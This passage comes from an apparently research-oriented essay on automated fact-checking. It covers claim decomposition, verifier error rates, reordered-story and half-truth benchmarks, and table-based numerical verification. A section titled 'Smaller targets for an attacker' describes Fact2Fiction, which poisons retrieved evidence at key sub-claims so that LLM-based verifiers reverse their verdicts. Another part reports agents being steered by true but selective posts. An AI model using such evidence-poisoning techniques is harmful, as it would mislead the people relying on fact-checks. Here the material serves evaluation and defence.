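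A claim with one false part can't be accepted more than 5% of the time, because the verifier passes that part only 5% of the time. The acceptance rate gets close to 5% when the shared fault is leniency, so that the verifier passes everything on a topic it has little information about. If the shared fault instead makes the verifier misjudge true and false parts alike, it rejects the true parts and therefore the claim.

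The 5% is an average over all kinds of detail, but an attacker can choose which kind to falsify. If the verifier misses a particular kind of falsehood 40% of the time, a 10-part claim containing one such falsehood will pass about 25% of the time, assuming 95% accuracy on the other nine parts.

Some systems use a softer rule because one mistaken rejection is enough to sink a true claim. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, follow Kamoi and colleagues in taking the harmonic mean of the parts' scores $s_i$, each between 0 and 1, and accepting the text if the result is above 0.5:

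$$H = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/s_i}$$

A low score lowers this mean much more than it would lower an ordinary average, but a false detail can still pass if the text is long enough. Suppose a false part scores 0.05 and every true part scores 0.95. With ten parts, $H$ is 0.34 and the verifier rejects the text. With twenty, $H$ is exactly 0.5, and with thirty it is 0.59, so the verifier accepts the text.

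### How splitting goes wrong

The parts often don't add up to the original claim, although the calculation above assumes they do. Hu and colleagues looked at cases where a verifier judged a whole text correctly but got it wrong once the text was split, and classified the splitting errors.

Splitting a claim can drop the link between its parts. In one of their examples, the claim is that France decided to cancel 183 Pakistanis' visas and deport 118 people because Imran Khan had criticized President Macron. The sub-claims covered the visas and the deportations but left out the alleged cause, so the verifier never checked it. Splitting can also drop qualifiers. If (b) lost the words "in the NASCAR Sprint Cup Series", evidence that Carpentier drove a Ford Fusion on an ordinary road would support it.

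Splitting a claim can also remove the details that show who or what it refers to. Splitting a sentence about the discovery of the tuberculosis bacterium produced "The bacterium was discovered in 1882", which could be about any bacterium. Gong and colleagues give the example of a claim that identifies a coach by his work with the Seattle Seahawks. One sub-claim is only that "the coach" was an employee of the Cleveland Browns, so the verifier can't tell which coach to look up.

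The most dangerous splitting errors change what the claim asserts. A false claim that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund became four sub-claims, each stating that one of the men did *not* found one of the institutions. All four are true, so a perfect verifier using the strict rule would accept the false claim. Splitting can also turn a true claim into false sub-claims. One text correctly described the Arctic Ocean as surrounded by North America, Europe and Asia, but it was split into sub-claims that each had one continent surrounding the ocean alone.

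Splitting a claim can introduce people and things that aren't in it. Sun, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate*, describe a claim about an actor who starred in the film *East/West*. The actor is Oleg Menshikov, but a system called BiDeV linked the description to an unrelated John Hanson and then checked the wrong man.

Parts can also be too small to be worth checking. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025), splitting "The String is a collection of poetry" further produced "String exists". Such fragments add searches and chances of error without testing anything. Splitting too little brings back the original problem. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), which trains a splitter to suit its verifier, reports a recurring failure in which the splitter left a compound statement whole and the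 verifier accepted it on partial evidence.

Different instructions for splitting a claim lead to different errors. FActScore's instructions mostly produced too many fragments. The instructions for VeriScore, a later method that keeps only statements it classifies as checkable, more often led to omissions. GPT-4o sorted the errors by type, and people agreed with it on 83% of a sample of 100.

Hu and colleagues then had a model review and repair its own splits. On a set of ChatGPT answers, this raised balanced accuracy with FActScore's instructions from 57.9% to 67.0%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported texts accepted and the share of unsupported texts rejected.) The same verifier scored 65.3% without splitting, so most of the gain only recovered accuracy that splitting had lost. The model could also leave a text unsplit during the review, which may account for part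 of the gain.

### When splitting helps and when it hurts

The table shows Hu and colleagues' results when the verifier judged each text whole and when it judged the text after splitting with FActScore's instructions. The texts were Wikipedia sentences from WiCE, ChatGPT answers from a dataset called FELM, and much longer answers from Bing Chat. AlignScore is a specialised verifier like MiniCheck, but weaker. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

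| Texts and verifier | Average sub-claims | Balanced accuracy, whole / split | Supported texts accepted, whole / split | Unsupported texts accepted, whole / split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE, AlignScore | 3.9 | 54.8% / 56.9% | 46.8% / 47.7% | 37.2% / 34.0% |
| WiCE, MiniCheck | 3.9 | 80.0% / 71.1% | 73.0% / 53.2% | 13.0% / 10.9% |
| FELM, MiniCheck | 8.7 | 56.8% / 56.3% | 38.4% / 80.8% | 24.7% / 68.2% |
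| FELM, GPT-4o-mini | 8.7 | 65.3% / 57.9% | 78.8% / 47.5% | 48.2% / 31.8% |
| Bing Chat, MiniCheck | 57.6 | 52.2% / 50.7% | 23.1% / 87.0% | 18.6% / 85.6% |
| Bing Chat, GPT-4o-mini | 57.6 | 54.6% / 49.6% | 83.7% / 16.8% | 74.5% / 17.6% |

On WiCE, splitting affected MiniCheck much as the strict rule predicts, even though the test used the harmonic mean. MiniCheck rejected a few more unsupported sentences, but its score on supported ones fell by 20 points. AlignScore was barely better than chance on whole sentences and improved slightly with splitting.

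On longer answers, splitting made MiniCheck accept more texts, whether or not they were supported. Its F1 score on FELM, which measures success on the supported texts, rose from 48 to 68, and Hu and colleagues count this as a benefit of splitting, but its balanced accuracy didn't improve. On the Bing Chat answers, it accepted 86% of the unsupported texts.

GPT-4o-mini shifted in the opposite direction and rejected most answers, true or false. The harmonic mean may explain the difference. One score very close to zero is enough to reject a text of almost any length, but dozens of good scores can outweigh a score of 0.1 or 0.2. If GPT-4o-mini gives more extreme scores than MiniCheck, the same rule will be stricter with GPT-4o-mini's scores than with MiniCheck's.

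Hu and colleagues explain the mixed results as a trade-off. If $A(k)$ is a verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity $k$, splitting pays when

$$A(k_{\text{part}})(1 - E) > A(k_{\text{whole}})(1 - e)$$

where $e$ is the error from one search and $E$ is the combined error from splitting the text and searching separately for every part. A strong verifier loses little accuracy on complex text, so it has less to gain from simpler parts and still suffers the extra errors.

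They didn't measure $E$ directly, but another of their experiments fits this account. They built texts of one to nine sentences from the Bing Chat answers and had GPT-4o split each text into a specified number of parts. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six parts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

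Even with the strict rule, strong models seem to gain little from splitting claims. *MiniCheck* (2024), the paper that introduced that verifier, reports almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for specialised verifiers. Splitting made checking two to four times as expensive, and the paper advises against it until it clearly improves accuracy.

The best size for a part also depends on the verifier. Lu and colleagues built claims containing one, two, four or more facts and measured how confident three models were in their verdicts. When given retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident with one fact per claim, an older 7-billion-parameter Llama with two, and a small model trained for fact-checking with four.

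They then trained a program to keep splitting claims as long as this raised the verifier's confidence. On claims of two or four facts from the search engine Perplexity, average accuracy rose by 12 points. On claims from ChatGPT, confidence rose but accuracy didn't. Accuracy on four-fact ChatGPT claims with retrieved evidence was 65%, compared with 81% to 89% for the other methods.

The proportion of true claims in each set may explain much of this contrast. Several of the other methods scored exactly 83.5% on the four-fact ChatGPT claims and exactly 39.2% on the Perplexity ones, probably because they rejected every claim. If so, most of the ChatGPT claims were false and most of the Perplexity claims were true. A method that accepts more claims would then do better on Perplexity and worse on ChatGPT, even if it were no better at telling true claims from false ones.

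The benefit of splitting a claim also depends on finding the right evidence for each part. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by about 6 points on the PHEMEPlus dataset when each sub-claim came with its own evidence, but the gain almost disappeared when every sub-claim got the same evidence as the whole claim. On the MMM-Fact dataset, adding sub-claims without matching evidence lowered macro-F1 by nearly 7 points.

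Results on claims about numbers conflict too. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports that splitting improved macro-F1 by 31.6%, but it also describes wrong verdicts caused by splitting claims too finely or not at all. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting made verdicts worse when a model already tried several lines of reasoning on each claim. Those lines of reasoning covered different aspects of the claim anyway, and the questions added by splitting sometimes drew the model towards side issues.

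### Results on longer chains

Gong and colleagues tested splitting claims on HoVer with gold evidence. With Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, splitting raised macro-F1 from 64.1 to 66.9 on 2-hop claims, from 64.6 to 65.6 on 3-hop claims and from 59.6 to 62.5 on 4-hop claims.

Their full system, which also summarises the evidence, shows the original claim to the model that checks each sub-claim. When they hid the original claim, the score hardly changed at two hops but fell from 66.4 to 62.6 at three and from 63.4 to 55.7 at four. This suggests that sub-claims from long chains often make no sense alone. On FEVEROUS-S, a set of simpler claims, hiding the original raised the score from 82.5 to 89.4. (FEVEROUS is a dataset of Wikipedia claims that draw on text and tables, and FEVEROUS-S is the part that needs only text.)

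In newer tests, systems have to find their own evidence. *Trification* (Barik, Shou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that plans its checks as a graph. Some steps search, some replace vague references with names, some draw intermediate conclusions, and the last step gives the verdict. Steps that don't depend on each other run at the same time.

Sun and colleagues' Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate (RRC) checks a claim without splitting it. It picks out the names in the claim, searches for each, and has a language model condense the results into one paragraph. The model then judges the whole claim, and judges it again if its confidence is below a set level. Sun and colleagues compared RRC with ProgramFC, BiDeV and two other systems that reason in steps, FOLK and Bootstrapping.

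The table shows macro-F1 scores. All the systems searched Wikipedia by word matching.

| System | Base model | HoVer, 2 hops | HoVer, 3 hops | HoVer, 4 hops | FEVEROUS-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramFC | DeepSeek-Coder | 69.8 | 60.3 | 56.4 | 65.6 |
| FOLK | DeepSeek-Coder | 71.8 | 61.3 | 54.9 | 64.1 |
| Bootstrapping | DeepSeek-Coder | 68.5 | 61.3 | 59.2 | 66.1 |
| BiDeV | DeepSeek-Coder | 67.9 | 62.0 | 58.9 | 68.6 |
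| RRC | DeepSeek-Coder | 69.3 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 72.6 |
| Trification | Not named | 75.1 | 66.4 | 66.2 | 74.7 |

Trification has the best scores, but Barik and colleagues describe their base model only as "high performance", and they compare it with published results from systems that ran on other models. Its lead could come from the model, the method or both. These figures also can't be compared with ReflectFact's, which come from gold evidence.

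The first five rows are a fairer comparison because they share a base model and search settings. FOLK and ProgramFC beat RRC on two-hop claims, which are easier to split, but RRC beat the other four methods on three-hop and four-hop claims.

RRC's second look accounts for much of its lead, which weakens the apparent case against splitting. Without it, RRC scored 65.2 at two hops and 61.7 at three, below BiDeV, although it stayed ahead at four hops and on FEVEROUS-S. With Qwen3-32B as the base model, RRC without the second look was behind BiDeV everywhere except at four hops, where they were level. Sun and colleagues report no test in which BiDeV also gets a second look.

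Barik and colleagues' most useful evidence comes from removing parts of their system, Trification, while keeping everything else the same. Without the steps that replace vague references, it lost 3.9 points on two-hop claims, 4.9 on three-hop claims and 5.2 on four-hop claims. Removing the intermediate conclusions as well brought the total loss to 9 to 12 points on HoVer, but only 4 on FEVEROUS-S. Connecting the parts therefore matters most for claims that need chains of facts.

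They also tried a version that revises its plan when evidence is missing. It corrected 28% of a sample of 2-hop claims and 50% of a sample of 4-hop claims. Both samples contained only claims that the ordinary version had got wrong, so the test didn't measure how many correct verdicts the new version would have turned into wrong ones. The new version also searched the web instead of Wikipedia. Of ten failures the team examined, seven involved search. One of the seven was a claim that Gregg Rolie is *not* a keyboardist, which the dataset labels as true. Rolie played keyboards in Santana and Journey, so the label seems to be wrong and the system right.

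Whether splitting helps can depend on the base model. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization* that ProgramFC beat a direct verdict from Qwen3-8B by 8 points at two hops, 5 at three and 11 at four. In the GPT-3.5 results they collected, ProgramFC lost to a direct verdict by 6 to 7 points at every hop count. Qwen3-8B's direct verdicts were right only 48% of the time at four hops, no better than guessing, so it had more to gain from any structure.

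Bu and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with the length of a model's reasoning chain up to a point and then fell. Shorter chains suited claims with fewer hops.

### Smaller targets for an attacker

An attacker who can plant false documents among a verifier's sources may find a claim's parts easier to attack than the whole. In *FACT2FICTION*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on AVeriTeC claims with two systems that split the work of checking a claim, DEFAME and InFact, and a simple one that searches for the whole claim. They counted how often planted evidence reversed a correct verdict.

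Splitting gave some protection against an earlier attack that targeted the whole claim. When the planted evidence equalled 8% of the genuine evidence, that attack reversed 57% of the simple system's verdicts, 42% of DEFAME's and 45% of InFact's. The systems also differ in other ways, so splitting may not explain the full gap.

Fact2Fiction, which aims false evidence at the sub-claims that most influence the verdict, removed most of this protection. With planted evidence equal to the same 8% of the genuine evidence, it reversed 66% of the simple system's verdicts, 64% of DEFAME's and 60% of InFact's. At 1%, it still reversed 42% of DEFAME's and 46% of InFact's, compared with 34% and 36% for the earlier attack.

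## Can a text mislead when every statement in it is true?

Verifying a text by splitting it up and checking the parts rests on the assumption that a text is true if all its parts are. A counterexample is a story in which Mike is violent, Amy breaks up with him, and she later goes out with John. Moving the outing to the start makes it look like the reason for the violence, even though every statement is still true. Readers expect a story to follow the order of events, and they tend to treat earlier events as causes of later ones.

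Putting true statements side by side can also suggest a link that doesn't exist. Chiang (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found that open models such as Llama-chat sometimes combine facts about different people or things with the same name. Each fact has a source, but the paragraph reads as if they were all about the same one. FActScore checks the facts one at a time, so it overrates these paragraphs. D-FActScore, a version designed for ambiguous names, scored four open models more than 10% lower.

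Omission misleads readers because they assume that a writer has included anything that would change the meaning. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) gives the example of an article reporting that crime in a district rose by 15% in a quarter. The figure is right, but the article leaves out that the police had changed how they counted incidents. A reader who doesn't know this will conclude that the district has become more dangerous.

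### A benchmark of reordered stories

Zheng, Lapata and Pan built a benchmark called MontageLie to test whether automatic checkers notice a false order of events. It has 1,303 source texts, averaging about 4,200 words. About half are transcripts of television episodes, and the rest are passages from books. Each comes with an accurate summary of about 260 words.

GPT-4o-mini broke each summary into a list of events in the order they happened. A program shuffled the list, and the model then wrote a new summary one event at a time, treating each event as happening after the ones before it. The amount of shuffling is the share of event pairs that end up in the wrong order:

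$$\text{ShuffleD} = \frac{\text{number of reversed pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of events. If the false version of Amy's story orders the events as outing, violence, break-up, two of the three pairs are reversed, so ShuffleD is 0.67.

Each summary has four false versions. The "easy" one has a ShuffleD of 0.80 to 0.90, which is close to telling the story backwards. ShuffleD is 0.55 to 0.65 for "medium", 0.30 to 0.40 for "hard" and 0.05 to 0.15 for "extreme". In a ten-event story, the extreme version reverses only three to six of the 45 pairs of events.

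The model also paraphrased every summary, true or false, with a different narrative technique such as flashback. A checker therefore has to work out when each event is supposed to have happened, because it can't rely on the order of sentences alone.

Two people, one of them an author of the paper, checked the false summaries and paraphrases for 50 of the stories. At every level, including the extreme one, where the shuffling was slight, they found that at least 96% of the false summaries changed the meaning, at least 98% kept the events themselves intact, and at least 94% read smoothly.

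### What the checkers noticed

A checker gives each summary a score for how well it matches the source. Zheng and colleagues measure success by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen accurate summary scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{accurate}} > s_{\text{false}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{accurate}} = s_{\text{false}})$$

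As a percentage, 100 means that every accurate summary outscores every false one, and 50 is what random scores would achieve.

| Checker | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 68.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, whole text | 65.8 | 65.8 | 63.1 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole text | 61.1 | 60.9 | 58.4 | 54.4 | 58.7 |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
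| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini, fact by fact | 50.9 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o-mini | 69.1 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore performs at chance on every level, including stories told almost backwards. It splits a text into separate facts, and because the accurate and false summaries contain the same facts, it tends to give both a high score. The same model does nearly 14 points better when it reads the whole text, so splitting the text removed information that the model could partly use.

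Reading the whole text doesn't solve the problem. On MontageLie, GPT-4o-mini ranks an accurate summary below a false one about a third of the time, and language models with fewer than two billion parameters do no better than chance. None of the tested models is close to the best models of late 2026, and there seem to be no published MontageLie scores for newer models.

Two somewhat newer studies, *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), had agents read streams of true social media posts. They found that 13 of 14 language models, all except Claude 4.5 Haiku, usually accepted rumours that the posts did not establish. The later study improved the agents' decisions by telling them whether any post directly supported the rumour.

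### Checking the order of events

DoveScore, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, adds a check on order to the usual check on facts. A language model first divides the text into events, such as a resignation, and descriptive facts that have no place in a sequence, such as that octopuses have three hearts. It checks each against the source. It then lists the correct events twice, in the order the source implies and in the order the text implies, and compares the lists:

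$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha\, S_E\, S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

$S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of events and descriptive facts that the source supports, $\alpha$ is the share of all facts that are events, and $S_{EO}$ is one minus the ShuffleD of the two lists. If every statement is true, the score is $1 - \alpha \times \text{ShuffleD}$, so it drops as the order gets worse.

DoveScore averages 8.6 points more than AlignScore, the best of the older methods that check a text in pieces. It leads GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text by only one point, and does slightly worse at the extreme level. The benchmark should also favor DoveScore, because DoveScore measures order with the same formula that Zheng and colleagues used to make the false summaries.

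The formula would give an AUC of 100 if the model carried out each step perfectly, because every accurate summary would score 1 and every reordered one would score less. The AUC on stories told almost backwards is 69, so the model must be making many mistakes in finding, checking or ordering the events. Zheng and colleagues single out the ordering step as most in need of work. Their version sorts the whole list at once, which takes less computation than comparing events in pairs but may be less accurate.

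A perfect version would still be poor at measuring how much a change of order matters, because it gives every pair of events equal weight. Suppose the three events in Amy's story come one after another in a ten-event summary. Moving the outing ahead of the other two reverses 2 of 45 pairs and lowers the score by at most 4.4 points, less than half the penalty for one trivial invented event. Swapping two unrelated events could lower the score as much as a reordering that shifts the blame for violence.

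DoveScore also can't detect omissions, since it only scores what the text contains. "Amy left Mike and later went out with John" would get a perfect score, although omitting the violence suggests that she left Mike for John. DoveScore can't detect a false causal hint either if the events are in the right order. One real example is "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher". Bills rose during Barack Obama's presidency, so the order is correct, but the wording suggests that his policies caused the rise.

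### Misleading or false?

One could object that these texts are misleading but not false, so a verifier that answers Supported is right. The philosopher Paul Grice similarly distinguished what a speaker states from what the speaker only implies. A speaker can take back an implication without contradiction, as in "Amy went out with John and Mike was violent towards her, but not in that order". If the speaker had said the violence came "afterwards", the false order would be part of the statement, and evidence could refute it.

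MontageLie probably contains both texts that state the order of events and texts that only imply it. Its instructions discouraged unnecessary linking phrases, so many false summaries may only imply the order. A paraphrase that uses flashback, however, usually has to state which event came earlier. The objection therefore applies to only part of the benchmark. It's also less persuasive for a checker that decides whether a summary matches its source, because the human reviewers agreed that the meaning had changed.

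A verifier can sometimes avoid this problem by stating what a text implies as an explicit claim and checking that. The claim-splitting method in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) restores relations of time, cause and comparison that a sentence leaves out, and adds the sentence's presuppositions. Given the false version of Amy's story, it might produce "Mike was violent towards Amy after she went out with John", which the source refutes. But the model may add a relation the writer didn't intend, and then refute a claim the writer didn't make.

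### Finding what a claim leaves out

Reordering at least leaves all the events in the text. To detect an omission, a verifier has to find a fact that isn't in the text and decide whether it matters. Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, define a half-truth as an accurate claim that omits "critical hidden evidence", meaning information that would make its implied message much less plausible. Their system, TRACER, re-examines the verdict of an ordinary verifier. On the claim about utility bills, it works roughly like this:

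1. It separates evidence that the claim already reflects, such as the rise in bills, from relevant evidence that it leaves out.
2. It infers the intended message, that Obama's economic policies were to blame.
3. It lists assumptions that the message depends on and asks whether the message would still be plausible if each were false. It keeps only the assumptions that make a difference.
4. It looks for omitted evidence about those assumptions, and finds that electricity prices rose faster under the previous president, George W. Bush.
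5. It changes the verdict from True to Half-True.

The third step, which checks which assumptions matter, prevents the system from treating every omission as deceptive. Without it, TRACER detected half-truths slightly better, but its macro-F1 across all three labels fell from 65.7 to 61.7 because it raised more false alarms.

Tang and colleagues tested TRACER on 2,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. ProgramFC, which writes its checks as a program, identified only 7% of the half-truths. HiSS, another method that splits claims, identified 38%, and adding TRACER raised this to 67%. About 45% of the claims that the combined system called Half-True had a different label, which was about the same share as with HiSS alone. Accuracy rose from 78.3% to 81.9%, but always answering False would have scored 75%.

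Omissions are easier to find in this test than in practice. The evidence came from PolitiFact's own articles, with the verdicts removed, so a journalist had already found the missing context. The test's Half-True label combines PolitiFact's Mostly True and Half True ratings. PolitiFact uses Half True for claims that are only "partially accurate", so some claims with the test's label probably contain a false statement as well as an omission.

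Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Debating the Unspoken*, present RADAR, a method in which the system has to search for its evidence. One language-model agent plays a politician who builds the best case for the claim from 20 retrieved passages, a second plays a scientist who looks for missing or selective context, and a third acts as judge. One claim is that the boxer Wladimir Klitschko auctioned his 1996 Olympic medal to help Ukrainian children. He did so in 2012, but someone reading the claim after Russia's 2022 invasion would probably connect the sale with the war. A single agent called the claim true, while the debate ended in a verdict of half-true.

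With GPT-4o-mini, RADAR's F1 score on half-truths was 56.5 when it searched for evidence and 61.1 when it received the full evidence. A simpler method with TRACER added scored 60.2 with the full evidence, so RADAR's debate seems to contribute little to spotting half-truths once the missing fact is available. Finding that fact matters more, since retrieving 20 passages instead of one raised the F1 score on half-truths from 41.8 to 61.5 in a sample of 150 claims.

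*RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages that combine text with other media, points to the same difficulty. Models could often work out from a claim and its context alone how readers would interpret a message, but they were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, especially when this depended on something the message left out.

Searching harder for omissions can also make a verifier worse. When Tang and colleagues varied the number of debating agents on the 150 claims, F1 on half-truths stayed at 60 with one, two or three agents, but F1 on true claims fell from 53.9 with one agent to 46.8 with two and 30.0 with three. Every claim leaves something out, so a critic can always find an omission.

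### What a verifier should report

A verifier therefore needs a rule for which omissions count. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, the test is whether a reasonable reader would need the missing fact to interpret the main claim fairly. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) classifies claims by the understanding they create, and treats a claim as only narrowly inaccurate if its errors leave that understanding essentially unchanged. Both rules require a judgement about readers that can't be made from the evidence alone.

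The verifier also has to decide how to express the result. Calling the claim about Klitschko's medal Refuted would be wrong, because he did sell it for that cause, but a plain Supported would leave the false impression in place. PolitiFact's scale reserves True for accurate statements with nothing significant missing. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) gives that scale to language models and adds a label for not enough information. A rating such as Half True signals a problem, but doesn't identify the missing fact or show whether the problem is an omission or a false detail.

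Other systems supply the missing fact. *Beware of deception* (2023) describes a detector that also edits a half-truth into a truthful statement. In its example, a claim that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for India's e-census omits that the government would provide them. *Latent Causal Void* (2026), a method for detecting misinformation in news, also writes out the missing fact, whereas most earlier detectors recorded only a label or category for the omission.

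The clearest report would probably give separate verdicts on what the text states and what it implies. For the medal, the verifier could label the sale Supported. It could then write out the likely inference that the sale was a response to the 2022 invasion, and label that Refuted, with the 2012 date as evidence. A reader who thinks the verifier has misread the claim can still accept the first verdict. The verifier would also need to know when the claim was circulating, because in 2013 the same sentence could not have suggested a connection with the invasion.

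## Why do numbers, comparisons and tables defeat verifiers trained on text?

About 36% of the claims worth checking in US presidential debates involve numbers, according to an analysis in *QuanTemp*. Checking a numerical claim such as "India borders 6 countries" often means counting, adding, subtracting or ranking to get a result that no sentence in the source states.

Suppose a verifier has this invented table of visits to three clinics, in thousands:

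| Clinic | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Northfield | 40 | 52 |
| Eastham | 35 | 66 |
| Westbury | 25 | 30 |

To check the claim "Eastham had 14,000 more visits than Northfield in 2024", the verifier has to find the two rows, choose the 2024 column and account for the figures being in thousands. It can then calculate that 66,000 − 52,000 = 14,000, so the claim is true.

Changing 14,000 to 66,000 makes the claim false, but it also makes the claim match the table better. The number 66 is in Eastham's row under 2024, while 14 isn't in the table. A verifier that relies on matching words will therefore rate the false version as better supported. An attacker can write claims like this from almost any table by presenting one of its numbers as the result of a calculation.

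Correct arithmetic doesn't help if the verifier starts from the wrong cells. In the 2023 column, Eastham is 5,000 visits behind Northfield. A verifier that overlooks the unit will find a difference of only 14 visits. The claim becomes multi-hop if, for example, it describes Eastham as the clinic that a certain doctor founded. The date comparisons in the 2019 attacks also combined a search with a calculation.

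### The first large tests with tables

*TabFact* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) contains 118,275 statements about 16,573 Wikipedia tables, each with fewer than 50 rows and 10 columns. Paid workers wrote simple statements about a single row and harder ones that needed an operation over several rows. The most common operations were counting and finding the highest or lowest value, and others included averages, differences and comparisons. Workers made the false statements by rewriting true ones without adding words like "not". A model that saw only the statements scored 50.5%, so the wording alone revealed almost nothing about whether a statement was true.

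Chen and colleagues tried two approaches. Table-BERT turned the table into stilted sentences, such as "row one's game is 51", and gave them to BERT along with the statement. The Latent Program Algorithm (LPA) searched for a short program that expressed the statement, using about 50 functions such as filter, count and average, and ran it on the table. Both were right about 65% of the time overall, about 79% on simple statements and 58% on harder ones. People scored 92.1% on a smaller sample.

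LPA was often right for the wrong reason. In a sample checked by hand, it matched the names and numbers in a statement to the table correctly 58% of the time. The right program was among its candidates in 51% of those cases, or about 30% of all statements. If LPA always chose the right program when it had one, and otherwise had an even chance of being right, its accuracy would be

$$0.30 + \frac{1 - 0.30}{2} = 0.65$$

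which is the score it got. For example, a program might test "Eastham had more visits than Westbury in 2024" using the 2023 column by mistake. It would compare 35 with 25 and still return the right verdict.

Later systems did much better on TabFact. *Dater* (2023) was the first to beat the human score, according to *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (2025). Dater uses a language model to break the statement into simpler ones, runs programs to do the numerical work, and then fills in the results. But TabFact supplies a small table that is certain to settle the statement, so a high score is little evidence that a system can find the right table.

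*FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) made verifiers search all of Wikipedia for both sentences and table cells. Its 87,026 claims average 25 words and punctuation marks, compared with 9 in FEVER. Each annotator received four consecutive sentences or a table from a Wikipedia page and wrote three claims. The first used only that material, the second added information from elsewhere, and the third altered one of the other two, for example by negating it. A different annotator then looked for evidence and chose the label.

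About 41% of the evidence sets in FEVEROUS contain only sentences, 32% only table cells and 27% both. One claim names the screenwriter of the film *Red Sundown*, the author of the original story and three of the author's pen names. The screenwriter and the author are listed in the summary box on the film's page, which counts as a table, and the pen names are in a sentence on the author's page.

The FEVEROUS score works like the FEVER score but also requires evidence for claims labelled "not enough information". A verifier may submit at most five sentences and 25 table cells, which must include a complete set of gold evidence. The first system from Aly and colleagues scored 18%. It found complete evidence for 29% of claims, and even when given the right table, it found only 69% of the cells it needed. With gold evidence, its verdicts had a macro-F1 of 70.

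Arithmetic played only a small part in these failures, since annotators named numerical reasoning as the main difficulty for only about 10% of claims. People also had trouble with large tables. When two annotators gave opposite verdicts, it was often because of a small error in counting many cells.

Claims in FEVEROUS-S can be checked using only text, so scores on it don't show whether decomposition systems, such as the one by Barik and colleagues, can read a table.

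### Scientific tables and the trouble with programs

*SCITAB* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of 1,225 claims, built from claims in computer science papers and the tables they describe. OpenAI's InstructGPT made false versions of the true claims with as few changes as possible, and also wrote claims that the table neither supports nor refutes. Trained students then checked them all.

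To check the claim that a pattern's "productivity" is 7.5% above random chance, a verifier has to match "productivity" to a column headed "Prod.", find the value 57.5%, supply the chance rate of 50%, and subtract. In a sample of 100 claims, checking took an average of 4.8 steps and a maximum of 11.

The table shows macro-F1 with all three labels. The 2026 scores come from *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (Saha, Lakshmanan and Ng, 2026). In that system, one agent plans the check, a second carries it out and a third reviews the result.

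| Verifier | SciTab score |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2023 test | 41 |
| GPT-4, 2023 test | 65 |
| Qwen 235B with three agents, 2026 test | 71 |
| Qwen 235B alone, reasoning in steps, 2026 test | 73 |
| One trained person, 60 claims | 85 |

The extra agents didn't help the largest model, but they raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 53 to 65 when a separate 20-billion-parameter model did the reviewing. The human score comes from one person, so the remaining 12-point gap is approximate. The comparison didn't include the strongest commercial models of 2026.

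A natural remedy is to have the model write a program and let a computer do the arithmetic. On SciTab this made things worse. With only Supported and Refuted claims, InstructGPT scored 68 whether it answered directly or reasoned in text first, while a method that wrote and ran Python programs scored 64. Lu and colleagues examined 50 of the program method's wrong verdicts to find out why:

| Source of the error | Share |
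|---|---|
| The program used the wrong cells | 50% |
| The claim was ambiguous and the program did not capture its meaning | 22% |
| The calculation gave an inaccurate result | 20% |
| The program had another fault, such as a missing variable | 8% |

Running the program prevents none of the errors in the first two rows, which make up 72% of the total. It can also cause errors of the third kind, because computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 does not equal 0.3, so a program that tests whether they are equal will reject a true claim. Rounding both sides before comparing them fixes this, but the program must specify how much to round.

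Database queries have similar limits. A query in SQL, the standard database language, can filter and add up thousands of rows without miscounting, but it needs a table with clear column names. Saha's team notes that such methods have difficulty with tables with several levels of headings, which are common in company reports and scientific papers.

### Finding the right cells

One of the examples that Saha and colleagues use comes from a mining company's sustainability report. The claim is that reused or recycled water made up 55.82% of all operational water use across all years. The table covers 2017 to 2023 and has one block of rows for all operations and another for mining operations only. Adding up the seven years for all operations gives

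$$\frac{1{,}099{,}107}{1{,}968{,}929} = 55.82\%$$

The amount of reused water is the same in both blocks, but total use is not. A verifier that takes total use from the mining block will get 74.8% and wrongly refute the claim. Each row has the same label in both blocks, so a verifier can tell the two rows apart only by the heading above each block.

A verifier can pick the right cells and still get a different answer. Averaging the seven yearly percentages gives 55.76%, because this counts every year equally, however much water the company used. Both methods are reasonable readings of "across all years", but only the first matches the claim to two decimal places.

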